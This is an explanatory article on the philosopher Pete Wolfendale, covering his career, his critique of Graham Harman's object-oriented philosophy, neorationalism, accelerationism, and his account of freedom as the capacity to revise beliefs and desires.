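# Pete Wolfendale: Career, Books and Writing on Artificial Intelligence

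## Who is Pete Wolfendale, and how has he worked as a philosopher?

Peter (Pete) Wolfendale is a British philosopher from the North East of England who writes on metaphysics, reason, value and the computational theory of mind. He took his doctorate at the University of Warwick and has worked mostly outside permanent university posts. The press Urbanomic has published his two books. *Object-Oriented Philosophy: The Noumenon's New Clothes* (2014) criticises Graham Harman's metaphysics of objects. *The Revenge of Reason* (2025) contains essays that go back some fifteen years, as he explains in the blog post *The Revenge of Reason is here!*. Much of his other work first appeared on his blog, Deontologistics, or in long threads on Twitter.

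Readers of contemporary European philosophy tend to know Wolfendale as an associate of Ray Brassier and Reza Negarestani, with whom he shares the label "neorationalism". People who follow AI debates are more likely to know his arguments about whether the output of language models means anything, or his project of "computational Kantianism", which reads Kant's account of the mind through AI research. His biography on Urbanomic's *Peter Wolfendale* page describes him as "a heretical Platonist, an unorthodox Kantian, and a minimalist Hegelian". On his blog he introduces himself more simply as "a systematic philosopher", which in this sense means someone who wants one coherent account of knowledge, morality, art and politics. The blogger Stephen Alexander responded to that introduction with a sceptical post, *Haddaway, Man! An Open Letter to Peter Wolfendale* (2025).

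### Education and posts

Wolfendale knew no philosophy when he began studying it as an undergraduate. In the interview *Philosophy and Normativity*, he tells Kai Peattie that the first idea to interest him was Karl Popper's view that scientific theories are those that observation could prove false. He then sided with Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, who doubted that science works by any such rule, and later came closer to Imre Lakatos, who tried to reconcile Popper's view with how scientists have actually worked. He calls this early contact with fallibilism, the idea that any belief may need correcting, "formative". It also meant that he started in analytic philosophy, the mainly English-speaking tradition rooted in logic and the study of language, although most people place him in the "continental" tradition of French and German thought. According to his biography at the online journal Glass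 Bead, he does his best to act as if the divide did not exist.

Both of Wolfendale's degrees are from Warwick. Glass Bead gives 2011 as the year he finished the second, while PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers and their publications, dates the dissertation to 2012. The later date is safer because it comes from the thesis record, and the gap may just be the months between finishing and graduating.

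In 2016 he joined the University of Johannesburg. The university's staff page, *Pete Wolfendale*, lists Rafael Winkler as his supervisor, which sounds more like a research fellowship than a lectureship. He recalls on the blog that by early 2020 he was lecturing to first-year undergraduates on Aristotle. His affiliation with Newcastle University is well attested. The Diffractions Collective, which interviewed him about computation and artificial general intelligence, describes him as a philosopher there, and PhilPeople lists his publications under the university's Philosophical Studies, but neither gives a job title or dates.

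He no longer seems to hold that post. In *Artificial reason*, a review of the second book for *Radical Philosophy*, Newson (2026) reports that Wolfendale lost it when the philosophy department collapsed. Newcastle University's undated *Philosophy Staff* page does not list Wolfendale, but it does list eight other people, including a head of philosophy, so "collapsed" may be too strong.

The New Centre for Research and Practice, an independent school that teaches online, describes him as an independent scholar. According to *Peter Wolfendale*, his author note in the online magazine Aeon, he normally lives in the North East of England but is "currently living in Yokohama, Japan". The note gives no dates for the stay. By spring 2026 he was living in the North East again, according to the biography beneath *The Revenge of Reason* (2026), his three-part piece about the book on the site Rorotoko.

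### The thesis on Heidegger

The title of Wolfendale's thesis, *The Question of Being: Heidegger and Beyond*, refers to the question with which Martin Heidegger opened *Being and Time* in 1927. We say that there is a stone in the road, a debt to pay, or a prime number between six and eight. We can ask whether each of these exists, but Heidegger wanted to ask the prior question of what we mean by "is", and whether we mean one thing by it or several. He thought that philosophers since the Greeks had skipped this question by picking out some supreme or basic kind of thing, such as God or substance, and explaining everything else in terms of it.

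According to The New Centre's profile, Wolfendale argued that Heidegger's interpreters had failed to do justice to the question's philosophical significance. In a later post on the history of metaphysics, he described trying to separate Heidegger's critique of the metaphysical tradition from the details of Heidegger's phenomenology (his method of describing how things show up for us in experience) and from the shifts between his early and late work. If the question makes sense outside Heidegger's method, then anyone who makes claims about what is real has to face it, not just Heideggerians, and they can use other methods to address it. The abstract follows that plan, starting with Heidegger's first formulation of the question and the constraints he placed on it, then turning to what is wrong with it and how to repair it.

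Wolfendale took his tools from the American philosopher Robert Brandom. They rest on the idea of a norm, a standard by which something said, thought or done counts as correct or incorrect. For example, the claim that Mary is Tom's aunt implies that Tom is Mary's nephew, and it follows from Mary being the sister of Tom's mother. A speaker who accepts that Mary is the aunt but denies that Tom is the nephew has made a mistake, and any listener is entitled to point it out. A toddler who calls out "aunt" whenever Mary walks in, but can draw neither inference, does not yet understand the word. Brandom's inferentialism generalises from cases like this, holding that the meaning of a statement lies in what follows from it and what it follows from. As Newson explains, Brandom also thinks of reasoning as social. When people give and ask for reasons, they reveal commitments they had taken on without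 noticing, and answer to one another for them.

Wolfendale denies that this adds strange entities to the world. In the third part of the Rorotoko piece, *The Revenge of Reason - A close-up* (2026), he writes that norms "are not metaphysically mysterious".

According to The New Centre's summary, Wolfendale planned to reach a unified understanding of metaphysics through an inferentialist analysis of the norms of discourse. He therefore asks what we commit ourselves to when we claim that something is really so, whereas Heidegger asks what it means to be. His *Essay on Transcendental Realism*, which dates from his doctoral years, takes this approach. In it, he argues that contemporary realists, both continental and analytic, lack an adequate concept of reality because they are unclear about what it is to talk about the real.

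*Wolfendale on transcendental realism* (2010), a reader's account from the time, sets out his argument step by step. Wolfendale begins with an opponent, the deflationist, who thinks "numbers really exist" adds nothing to "numbers exist". If the deflationist is right, then Platonists, who affirm that numbers really exist, and nominalists, who deny it, are arguing about nothing. Wolfendale thinks their disagreement is real, so he has to explain what "really" adds, and he can't base that explanation on a theory of what exists without arguing in a circle. He looks for it instead in the rules for settling disputes. In his view, we are describing the world rather than interpreting it only if we give the world complete authority over whether what we say is true, and such description is possible because we can get things wrong.

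He also needs to explain why starting from thought does not make the world depend on thought. He uses Brandom's distinction between sense dependence and reference dependence. "Visible" is sense-dependent on seeing, because nobody can understand the word without understanding what seeing is, but it is not reference-dependent on seeing, because there could be visible things in a universe where nothing ever sees. Wolfendale thinks that, similarly, we have to understand the structure of thought to understand the structure of the world, but the world could exist with no thinkers in it.

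A sympathetic critic questioned whether Brandom's tools are adequate for this. The blog post *Sellars, Inferentialism and Mathematical Ontology* discusses Brandom's example of a physicist who learns to report subatomic particles from the tracks in a cloud chamber without making an inference. For Brandom, a physicist who does this reliably, and knows it, is observing the particles. The philosopher John McDowell replied with the example of a man who reports that his neighbour is home whenever he sees the neighbour's car in the drive. By Brandom's standard, the man observes that the neighbour is home, just as he would if the neighbour stood in front of him. This seems to leave out something about our contact with the world. The critic argues that strict inferentialism reduces experience to judgement and loses the "thick" sense of reality that Wolfendale wants. Wilfrid Sellars, Brandom's main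 source, had kept a causal tie between utterances and physical events to avoid this loss, and the critic reads Wolfendale as accepting some such correction.

The difficulty looks real. "Give the world complete authority" is itself a rule about how to treat claims. Under it, speakers must defer to the world, but it doesn't explain how the world shows a claim to be right or wrong. To explain that, Wolfendale needs some theory of perception as well as a theory of discourse. His answer to where metaphysics should get its content is at least consistent. The Glass Bead biography describes metaphysics as an empirical inquiry, continuous with science, and the study of rationality only marks out its limits.

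### Deontologistics

Wolfendale calls that study of rationality "fundamental deontology". It covers the obligations that anyone takes on by thinking and talking at all, so it is wider than the moral theory that one must follow the rules whatever the consequences. Alexander takes the blog's name to refer to that moral theory, but Wolfendale's wider subject explains the name better.

Wolfendale's blog was active by May 2010, and by then he had written enough posts about Harman to publish an inventory of those posts. He has since sorted the blog into phases, and he advises newcomers to begin with the newer writings, which make up Phase 3, and then try the interviews.

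In its early years, Deontologistics belonged to a circle of philosophy blogs whose writers answered one another at length. In 2010, for example, another blogger drafted a summary of Wolfendale's paper on transcendental realism, which he had posted as a PDF and no journal had accepted. Wolfendale objected by email to the wording of one claim, the blogger revised it, and Wolfendale then wrote a further post to clarify what was still vague.

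For some years Wolfendale posted thoughts on Twitter, and occasionally on Facebook, and copied them to his blog in a series called Thoughts from Elsewhere. Over time, some of his Twitter threads grew to the length of essays. He describes the change in "Meet the New Blog, Same as the Old Blog", a post from 2021 or later that marked a redesign of the site. One thread was on the French philosopher François Laruelle, the subject he least wanted, which his followers had chosen by vote. It had passed 300 tweets when he wrote the post, and he had not finished it. He planned to use the blog to edit and extend such material and make it permanent.

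In the same post, he comes closest to stating how he means to work. He had come to see the blog as "the nexus of my philosophical work, rather than some sideshow". Some posts had far more readers than any of his publications, and he thought many were better for using casual links in place of "fussy references". He gave the example of "Mark", evidently the cultural theorist Mark Fisher, whose blog had been more influential than most journal articles. He also accepted that he would never have a traditional academic career, because the metrics were against him, and that he would have to piece together a living from writing, teaching and speaking. He rejected a suggestion that he move to the newsletter service Substack, because he regards his writing as a public practice and did not want to build a paywall. Instead, he opened a page for voluntary subscriptions.

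His claim about readership is plausible. PhilPeople shows a figure of 3,044 beside the *Essay on Transcendental Realism*, then a free manuscript, and 76 beside a 2019 article in the journal *Angelaki*. If those are counts of views, as they appear to be, the essay has had about forty times as many. Publishing this way is also faster. In 2016 the Johannesburg page listed the *Angelaki* article, "The Reformatting of Homo Sapiens", as forthcoming in a book, three years before it appeared in the journal. Few journals would have published one author on subjects as varied as Laruelle, formal verification and the history of the word "ontology".

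The Johannesburg page lists four articles by Wolfendale in peer-reviewed journals between 2012 and 2016. But most of his writing never went through review, and a thread on rule-following, reposted in Thoughts from Elsewhere, shows what can go wrong as a result. The thread discusses a problem from Wittgenstein: if applying a rule correctly takes a further rule for interpreting it, that rule needs another, and so on without end. Saul Kripke made the problem more precise with an example from arithmetic. Whatever sums you have done so far fit addition, but they also fit a function that matches addition up to some point and then gives a fixed answer. Kripke asked what makes it the case that you meant addition.

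Wolfendale replies that philosophers have wrongly treated two cases as one. Everyday words such as "doll" may well be indeterminate in the way Wittgenstein feared. "Plus" is different, because computer scientists specify addition formally and check that programs carry it out. Machines can break, but engineers build in error correction, and on Brandom's account something needs only a capacity to correct erroneous behaviour to count as governed by norms.

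This is a fresh approach to an old problem, and the point about error correction is good. But Kripke had considered machines too. A machine counts as adding, and as malfunctioning when it gives the wrong sum, only relative to what its designers meant it to do, so the sceptic can ask the same question about what the designers meant. A formal specification does not obviously help, because somebody has to interpret it. In the thread, Wolfendale addresses the worry about breakdown but not this one, which a referee would probably have made him answer.

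Late publication has also made Wolfendale's work harder to cite. The *Essay on Transcendental Realism* circulated as a manuscript for about fifteen years before it became a chapter of his second book. Urbanomic's excerpt opens in almost the same words as the manuscript. When he announced the book, Wolfendale was pleased that people would "finally be able to reference" pieces he had written or given as talks long before. He attributed the delay partly to irregular employment. He added that the book might not contain a fully articulated system, but that it did outline an integrated worldview.

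## What does his first book argue against object-oriented philosophy?

Wolfendale's first book is a 458-page criticism of one philosopher, Graham Harman. In 2007 Harman spoke at a workshop in London with Ray Brassier, Iain Hamilton Grant and Quentin Meillassoux, and the four became known as the speculative realists. They agreed on little except their opposition to what Meillassoux called correlationism, the view that we can know things only as they relate to our own ways of knowing, not as they are in themselves.

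### Harman's withdrawn objects

Correlationism goes back to Immanuel Kant. Kant argued that we can know a hammer only as it appears to creatures with human senses and concepts. He used the word "noumenon" for the hammer as it is apart from how it appears. He thought we can think of a noumenon but can't know what it is like, and he concluded that philosophers should stop trying to describe it.

Harman agrees that the carpenter never reaches the hammer itself, but he thinks the same is true of nonhuman things such as the nail. Each deals with what Harman calls a "sensual" hammer, a sort of caricature, while the real hammer "withdraws" from every relation. This makes it hard to see how a hammer ever drives in a nail, so Harman offers a theory of "vicarious causation", in which one real object affects another only through a sensual go-between. He models this on metaphors and jokes, which he thinks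 can put us in touch with a thing without giving us knowledge of it.

In *Objects and Objections*, their conversation at the book's launch, Mackay and Wolfendale discussed why such a strange picture caught on in the art world and across the humanities. Wolfendale thinks it joins two ideas that many people there already held: that we never know things as they are, and that humans are just one kind of thing among others. His subtitle, *The Noumenon's New Clothes*, alludes to Hans Christian Andersen's naked emperor. Wolfendale's charge is that Harman claims to have escaped correlationism but has turned it into a theory of everything.

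### From blog posts to a book

By June 2010 Wolfendale had written so much about Harman on his blog that Harman offered him a choice. Wolfendale could condense his objections into one post, which Harman would answer, or publish an article. Wolfendale chose the post. Harman wrote back the same day that he couldn't give long answers to long blog posts, but would gladly respond to a published critique. Wolfendale took this to mean that the offer to answer a post had lapsed. In *Skirmishes*, his book of replies to critics, Harman (2020) says he was busy and probably forgot what he had written the day before.

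The article, *The Noumenon's New Clothes (Part 1)* (Wolfendale, 2012), came out in the journal *Speculations* in September 2012. Wolfendale promised a second part in a later issue, but it grew into a book. He thanks Brassier, among others, for discussions that improved the article. Brassier also wrote the book's postscript, "Speculative Autopsy", in which he asks whether speculative realism ever existed.

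Urbanomic published Wolfendale's *Object-Oriented Philosophy* in October 2014. Its endorsements include a comment from Harman, "The man is relentless." Aeon's author note dates the book to 2019, and PhilPeople lists it under both years. The later date seems to come from MIT Press. Penguin's New Zealand site lists the book as a 2019 MIT Press paperback, but the ISBN is the same as that of Urbanomic's edition, so 2014 is the correct date.

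### The argument from tools

Harman's best-known argument starts from Heidegger's account of tools. A carpenter putting up shelves attends to the shelves rather than the hammer, which she notices when it breaks. Harman infers that the hammer's real being lies in its unnoticed working, which neither using nor studying the hammer can reveal.

Wolfendale first objects that Harman replaces Heidegger's examples of things we use with things we rely on, such as floorboards, gravity and oxygen. A carpenter is aware of her hammer even while her attention is elsewhere, and she can attend to her grip on it whenever she likes, but she may not be aware of the oxygen at all. It is trivially true that we are unaware of whatever we depend on without awareness, but we can't conclude anything about hammers from this.

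Wolfendale also thinks Harman misreads Heidegger's example of the broken hammer. A hammer can break only if there is something it should have done, so the carpenter must already understand it as a hammer. When the head flies off, she has a reason to rethink what it can do, and she may end up studying metal fatigue. Wolfendale takes Heidegger to mean that she has moved from one kind of understanding to another, not that she has encountered something no understanding can reach.

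Harman says openly that Heidegger would not endorse his version, so showing that he misreads Heidegger isn't enough to refute him. Wolfendale's more serious objection is that Harman contradicts himself. Harman first defines each tool by its function. The bolt serves the girder, the girder serves the bridge, and so on until the whole world is one machine. But then no separate objects remain, and nothing could ever change. To avoid this, Harman says that every object holds something in reserve, outside all its relations. Yet he still describes this reserve in terms of function, which is a relation. When a frozen lake supports a heavy appliance, Harman says, even this supporting is not the lake's real being. Wolfendale complains that Harman only ever says what that being is not, and thinks a contradiction this deep should have made Harman give up one of his premises.

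### From "never everything" to "never anything"

Another of Harman's arguments does without most of this machinery. The hammer can always surprise us: it may shatter, or rust sooner than anyone expected. In outline, Wolfendale reconstructs the reasoning like this:

1. We don't know every feature of the hammer, and no use of it brings out everything it can do.
2. We could never know every feature, or bring out every capacity.
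3. This is because the hammer has some feature that nothing can ever encounter.
4. That feature is the hammer's essence, so whatever we encounter is not the real hammer.

Inferring "we could never" from "we don't" is invalid, but Wolfendale doesn't dwell on this, since many people would accept the conclusion on other grounds. The problem he presses is with the claim that the hammer has a feature nothing can encounter. If the hammer has infinitely many features and we can learn only finitely many, some will always be left over, but no particular feature has to be out of reach. Similarly, counting can reach any whole number, even though nobody will ever finish counting them all.

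The final step is worse, because Harman infers from one hidden feature that the whole hammer is hidden. He tries to justify this by saying that nothing can touch an object "in part", since in a sense objects have no parts. As Wolfendale points out, this helps only if an object's features are parts of it, which is doubtful.

Harman places what we miss about a hammer in the hammer itself, rather than in our limited minds, because a nail doesn't encounter all of the hammer either. The hammer's capacity to rust, for example, plays no part when it hits the nail. But the hammer still hits the nail. A person can seem to know something about a thing while knowing nothing about it. It is much harder to find an equivalent for the nail, because the nail wouldn't move if none of the hammer's capacities came into play. Wolfendale traces the confusion to Harman's description of causes as succeeding or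 failing, as if the hammer were trying to do something.

Harman's shortest argument is that knowing a thing is different from being it. Even perfect knowledge of a tree would not grow roots, he says, and by the same reasoning perfect knowledge of a hammer would not drive in nails. Nobody disputes that, but Harman concludes that perfect knowledge is impossible, and Wolfendale works out what premises he would need. One is that when a carpenter knows something about a hammer, the hammer as she knows it must be the same, in that respect, as the hammer itself. For her to know it completely, the two would have to be the same in every respect. Another is Leibniz's principle that things that share every property are the same thing. Her complete knowledge would then be a hammer, which is absurd.

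The mistake lies in "the same". A correct description represents the hammer as weighing half a kilo without itself weighing half a kilo. The argument works only if the carpenter's knowledge involves a second hammer that has weight and hardness in exactly the sense the first does. This second hammer is very close to Harman's sensual hammer, whose existence he was trying to prove. Even if the argument worked, it would rule out only complete knowledge, so the carpenter could still know that the head is steel.

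Harman could deny the charge that he turns a limit on what we know into a claim about what things are. He might say that he begins with a claim about all relations, and that human knowledge is just one of them. But he still has to give some reason for thinking that a nail relates to a hammer as a knower relates to what is known. The reasons Wolfendale finds come largely from reflection on what people notice and fail to notice, and to that extent the charge holds.

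Kant also held that concepts such as number and cause give us knowledge only of things that can appear to us, so we can't know how many things in themselves there are, or what they do. Harman says that there are many, that each has its own essence, and that they affect one another indirectly. Wolfendale asks how Harman could know this. If sensual objects can't teach us anything about where one real object ends and another begins, then the sun and the sea might be one thing. This is probably Wolfendale's best objection, because Harman had appealed to the obvious existence of separate objects when he rejected the single world-machine.

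### What it is to talk about the real

The book offers no rival metaphysics, as Wolfendale acknowledged at its launch. His alternative is in the *Essay on Transcendental Realism*, where he argues that before describing reality in itself, we must explain what it means to talk about it. "In itself" can mean independent of minds, in the sense that a hammer would exist even if no minds did. It can also mean independent of attitudes, in the sense that what the hammer is like doesn't depend on what anyone takes it to be like. Unlike mind independence, which concerns what exists, attitude independence concerns what can settle an argument, so we can understand it before we have any theory of what exists.

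Wolfendale suggests that Harman relies on the first meaning because he models thought on experience, in which things appear to us. Wolfendale models it on making claims, which we have to answer for. If two readers disagree about whether Harry Potter has a secret half-sister, J. K. Rowling's opinion has a special authority. Nobody's opinion has that authority when two carpenters disagree about whether a hammer's head is steel. A metallurgist's opinion counts only because she is reliable, and the carpenters can question whether she is reliable in this case.

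Wolfendale answers the correlationist objection that "steel" is still the carpenters' concept by arguing that the world can force us to change our concepts. Suppose we hold that anything that tastes sour is an acid, and that acids turn litmus paper red. Then we find a sour liquid that turns it blue. If we accept the observation, we have to change at least one of the rules, whatever anyone would prefer. On this account, a hammer that rusts too soon gives the carpenter a chance to correct her idea of it, whereas Harman takes the same surprise as evidence that the real hammer is out of reach.

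Wolfendale concedes that we can't question all our concepts at once, because we need some of them to examine the others. But he thinks no concept used in objective claims is permanently beyond question. This is enough to make sense of trying to describe things as they are in themselves, even if we never finish. At the launch he went further and said we can know things in themselves. To support that, he would also have to show that revising our concepts tends to bring them closer to the truth, not just that we can revise them.

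### Harman's reply

The early exchanges over the book were bad-tempered. In the blog post *On Wolfendale and His Critics*, a friend of Wolfendale's complains that Harman and the philosopher Jon Cogburn had criticised the book with little attention to its arguments, but grants that Cogburn had read through it. Harman responds much more fully in *Skirmishes*, which has about a hundred pages on Wolfendale. He calls Wolfendale's book an "ISIS-like assault", but he also praises its summary of his position and adopts its division of the subject for his own answer.

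Graham Harman defends the noumenon and doesn't deny reviving it, which is a good answer to any suggestion that he brought Kant back in disguise. He finds it odd that the book's subtitle, *The Noumenon's New Clothes*, casts the noumenon as the emperor, since most philosophers after Kant have attacked the idea. He adds that the thing in itself is the best remedy for the dogmatism Kant opposed, because anyone who accepts it must give up claims to know reality directly. Accepting it limits what Harman can say about the inner nature of a hammer, but doesn't by itself give him a way to count hammers.

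Harman is plainly right on one point of interpretation. Wolfendale had written that Harman often uses "being" for the totality of objects, and cited a page of *Tool-Being*, Harman's first book. Harman replies that on that page he criticises Heidegger for treating tools as a single global system, and that Wolfendale later acknowledges that Harman rejects such a totality.

Harman also accuses Wolfendale of scientism, which he defines as making science the final authority on metaphysical questions. Wolfendale had already answered this at the launch, saying that he gave science its due and that on Harman's view even our best science could never be literally true.

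Wolfendale and Harman disagree mainly about where philosophy should begin. Wolfendale thinks metaphysics has to wait for an account of knowledge, while Harman thinks epistemology is itself a bad metaphysics, because it makes the relation between thought and world the basis of every other relation. In *Speculative Realism*, a survey in the same issue of *Speculations* as Wolfendale's article, Morelle describes a similar stalemate between Harman and Brassier. He thinks their positions tend to refute each other, because rejecting either one involves accepting something close to the other.

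If Harman is right about epistemology, Wolfendale can't fault him for failing to start there, and many of the book's complaints about method lose their force. But the book's objections to Harman's inferences don't depend on a theory of knowledge, so he can't answer them by refusing to begin with one. Someone who rejects epistemology altogether can still see that "never everything" does not imply "never anything", and that a description of a heavy object need not be heavy.

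## What is neorationalism, and what does "The Revenge of Reason" argue?

The three philosophers known as neorationalists are Wolfendale, Brassier and the Iranian Reza Negarestani. In a short blog post, *On Neorationalism*, Wolfendale (2018) wrote that none of them chose the name or ever defined it. He suggested one commitment that might set them apart from their opponents: rejecting "all rational intuition in the name of reason". The post later became the *Introduction* to *The Revenge of Reason*.

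Rational intuition is supposed to be the mind's power to see that something is true without working it out from anything else. Descartes thought this was how he knew that he existed and that a triangle has three sides. Wolfendale denies that we have this power or any special insight into reasoning itself, so we have to find out how reasoning works and how far it can go.

His evidence comes from mathematical logic. Bertrand Russell disproved the seemingly obvious assumption that any clear description picks out a set, the collection of things that fit it. His counterexample was "sets that are not members of themselves", because a set of all such sets would be a member of itself if and only if it wasn't. Kurt Gödel later proved that no consistent list of axioms that a machine could write out will prove every truth of arithmetic, and Alan Turing worked out what machines can and can't calculate.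 Wolfendale concludes that we learn what reason is from the mathematics of computation, not by looking inward. He thinks this is the main difference between the neorationalists and older rationalists such as Descartes and Leibniz.

These results show that intuition can mislead us, but they don't show that we lack it. Gödel himself believed that mathematicians have something like a perception of sets. A neorationalist could accept this as long as whatever seems obvious stays open to correction, which is all that Wolfendale's later arguments require.

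Brassier came to the circle through nihilism. In *Nihil Unbound* (2007), he argued that science has revealed a universe without purpose, and that philosophers should stop trying to console us for it. He later defended Prometheanism, the view that we have no reason to assume a fixed limit to how far we can change ourselves and our world. Negarestani, who wrote *Intelligence and Spirit*, asks what becomes of our idea of the human if we take reason seriously. Wolfendale's main contribution is an account of freedom. In the abstract of his talk *Prometheanism and Rationalism ~ Part 2*, he argues that Prometheans need rationalism because it explains positive freedom, meaning the abilities people need in order to choose, rather than just the absence of interference.

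### Rationalist inhumanism

Negarestani (2014), in *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part I*, presents inhumanism as humanism carried further, not as hostility to people. His argument in the second part, also in e-flux, starts from what it means to commit oneself to something. Suppose an eighteenth-century pamphleteer writes that all men have rights because they can reason. He has committed himself to rights for women and for enslaved people, whatever he pictured when he wrote "men". If he works through the consequences, he will have to give up that picture. Negarestani thinks this will happen to every picture of the human, and he borrows Michel Foucault's image of a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea to describe it. The capacity to reason remains, and he thinks that whatever has it need not be an individual person, or even alive.

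Negarestani's later summary, *The Inhuman (shortened version)* (2022), calls essentialist humanism and anti-humanism two faces of the same coin. The essentialist thinks humans have a fixed nature, perhaps biological or God-given, and the anti-humanist tries to debunk this idea. Negarestani adds that he now has objections to his original essay, but leaves them for another occasion.

Wolfendale's version is more concerned with how reason could have come about. In *The Reformatting of Homo Sapiens*, he places himself between critical posthumanists such as Rosi Braidotti, who want to break down the opposition between humans and other animals, and transhumanists such as Nick Bostrom, who want to enhance humans with technology. He accepts that transhumanists can be naive about how much of the old humanism they keep. He wants to keep one part of it, the idea that reason makes us different, so he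 has to explain how an animal brain could come to reason about things it did not evolve to deal with.

Wolfendale begins with what he calls drives, systems that turn an input into a suitable response. A plant's roots find water through hormone signals, but nothing in the plant represents the soil. Some animals combine information from many drives into one model of their surroundings. If the model includes the animal itself, the animal can select between behaviours instead of just reacting. That is a kind of mind, but evolution has fitted it to a limited range of problems.

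Wolfendale explains what is missing using the frame problem, which AI researchers met when they tried to write practical skills down as explicit reasoning. A program for cooking an omelette has to assume that a change in the weather won't stop the eggs from setting, and it needs endlessly many such assumptions. A practised cook doesn't have this problem, because her habits leave such things out. But she can't cope by habit alone when one of them matters. If she moves to a mountain village, her boiled eggs will come out runny, and she won't understand why until somebody tells her that water boils at a lower temperature where the air is thinner.

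Nothing limits in advance what a sentence may imply, so a sentence about air pressure can turn out to be relevant to eggs. Wolfendale calls this capacity to consider what our habits leave out "un-framing". In his own example, our bodies evolved to judge the weight of things on Earth, and those judgements go wrong on the Moon. Physicists define mass by its relation to force and acceleration, so the concept works in both places, even for someone who can't imagine what lifting a rock on the Moon feels like.

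Wolfendale argues that language and tools developed together and in turn changed the brains of the people who used them. This is the "reformatting" of his title. He concludes that there is no reason to think rationality is permanently tied to bodies like ours. His argument explains how our knowledge can outgrow what our brains evolved to picture, but it doesn't yet show that anything with a very different body could reason. To show that, he would need either an actual case or a full account of what reasoning requires.

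### Accelerationism and Nick Land

Negarestani's essay appeared again in 2014 in *#Accelerate*, an Urbanomic anthology, alongside Brassier's defence of Prometheanism. Accelerationists, on the left and the right, think that social change comes from intensifying technological or capitalist processes, not from resisting them. Many critics thought this meant making capitalism so unbearable that people revolt. In his blog post "So, Accelerationism, What's All That About?", Wolfendale replied that nobody in the anthology believed this. Even Nick Land, its best-known contributor on the right, wanted more capitalism because he liked it.

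Wolfendale argues, in a passage Newson quotes from the new book, that the move from capitalism to whatever follows should resemble the move from feudalism to capitalism, which took centuries and had no single moment of revolution. He calls the move beyond capitalism "a complex process that can and should be accelerated". Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, the best-known left-accelerationists, want automation to shorten the working week, whereas an employer might use it to cut the wage bill. Wolfendale responded to Fred Turner's criticism of them in *Peter Wolfendale's Brief 8-Point Response to Fred Turner's Critique of Accelerationism*. He wrote that equating embracing technology with spreading capitalism was a severe misreading.

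Land, who taught philosophy at Warwick until the late 1990s, makes that equation. A thermostat corrects any drift from a set temperature. Land thinks capitalism does the opposite, because trade pays for industry, industry gives people more to trade, and each speeds up the other. In his account, the process has no goal beyond its own growth, and it depends on humans for a while without being under their control. He considers left-accelerationism hopeless because he thinks anything that reliably speeds up a society is capital.

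This last step wins the argument by definition, because a publicly funded vaccine programme that sped up biology would also have to count as capital. Land's better argument is that deliberation takes time, and the faster things change, the less time people have for it. A public debate about where technology is heading may therefore begin only when it is too late to matter. If he is right, people's ability in principle to revise their goals doesn't help much.

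*Accelerationism Prometheanism Mythotechnesis* notes that Land once inspired both Negarestani and Brassier. Negarestani has since broken with him completely. In his latest attack, Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), a talk he warns "is not going to be polite", he accuses Land of treating whatever wins as if it deserved to win. A firm's ability to drive out its rivals doesn't show that it should. Its success also doesn't reveal what the market was selecting for. Hearts, for example, make a thumping sound as well as pumping blood, but evolution favoured them because they pump blood.

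Negarestani finds a similar error in Land's argument about Pythia, Land's name for a superintelligent oracle. Land claims that if we need Pythia to get everything we want, then Pythia is what we really want. Negarestani answers that he needs oxygen to write, but it doesn't follow that he wants oxygen rather than writing.

These are good objections to Land's judgment of what is right, but they don't refute his prediction. Someone could agree that winning proves nothing about merit and still expect capital to outrun every attempt to govern it. Negarestani accepts that thinking can't simply steer history, and compares thinking to designing the steering gear. He wants institutions in which people can challenge what a powerful system does and repair it when it fails. Whether anyone can build them fast enough is an empirical question, and he can't settle it by showing that Land reasons badly.

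### Freedom as revision

Accelerationism may since have faded as a movement, as an essay in e-flux (2025) suggests, but in *The Revenge of Reason* Wolfendale still treats it as one application of a more general theory of freedom. The book has a preface by Brassier, essays on subjects from the philosophy of art to the metaphysics of Gilles Deleuze, and three interviews.

Its main argument joins two claims. The first, about belief, is that no concept or assumption is a foundation and that reasoning consists in being able to revise any of them. The second is that freedom is the same ability applied to what we want and do. Wolfendale considers the link between the two his most original contribution. A chess program can be very good at winning, but it can't ask whether chess is worth playing. For Wolfendale, an agent is free if she can ask that sort of question about any of her desires, principles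 or projects.

Wolfendale takes an example from the mathematical physicist Jonathan Gorard, who had always been the cleverest person in the room until another student on his course immediately saw the answer to a problem he was struggling with. Gorard realised he was not who he had thought he was. This was a relief, because he no longer had to do pure mathematics to meet other people's expectations and could work on the applied problems he found more interesting.

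Wolfendale thinks we all have conflicts like this among our beliefs and desires, and mostly don't notice them until something forces us to choose. He thinks we make ourselves by how we respond, so he rejects the idea that Gorard discovered a true self that had been there all along.

Belief and desire are less alike than Wolfendale suggests, though his account of how people change is attractive. A chemist who revises her beliefs about acids is trying to end up with true ones, but when someone wants both to travel and to settle down, it isn't clear what would make one choice correct. Gorard knew that he wasn't the best, but that fact didn't settle what he should do next. He decided that based on his interest in applied problems.

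### Does revision need a fixed standard?

Any revision seems to need some standard to judge whether it is an improvement, but that doesn't mean every revision must use the same one. Each standard can be revised in turn as long as enough others stay in place, just as sailors can replace every plank of a ship at sea if they always have enough other planks to stand on. Gorard relied on what interested him, and ten years later he could question that interest by asking whether the work did anyone any good.

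Some things do seem to stay fixed throughout. To revise a belief, a person must be able to notice that two beliefs conflict and treat the conflict as a reason to change one of them. Negarestani allows for this when he says that inhumanism revises the human while "preserving certain invariances". Wolfendale could likewise say that the ability to notice conflicts is part of revising rather than another belief to revise. That would limit the claim that everything is open to revision, but not damage it.

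Desires are harder, because if Gorard can question every aim in the light of some other aim, the ones he ends up with might seem arbitrary. In "Why Does Anything Matter?", an essay in the book that Newson quotes, Wolfendale argues that one thing matters whoever we are and whatever we want, namely that something must matter. He concludes that we should all care about our own and other people's freedom. His reasoning seems to be that anyone who cares about something has reason to want to be able to pursue it, and to change course if it proves not to be worth pursuing.

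That gives each of us a reason to value our own freedom, but a dictator could accept it and still lock people up. Wolfendale's best way to extend the argument to other people's freedom is probably through Brandom's view that reasoning is social. If I find out what I am committed to by having to answer other people, I need people around me who are free to disagree. But the dictator might need only a few frank advisers, so the argument supports some freedom for some others, which is much less than Wolfendale wants.

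Newson's different objection is that Wolfendale says free beings have no final goal, then gives them one they are not free to give up, the endless revision of goals. She thinks he has only found a new name for what older philosophers called the good, much as utilitarians did with "utility". The paradox itself is not very worrying. John Stuart Mill held that a person can't use his freedom to sell himself into slavery, and few people think this makes his idea of freedom incoherent.

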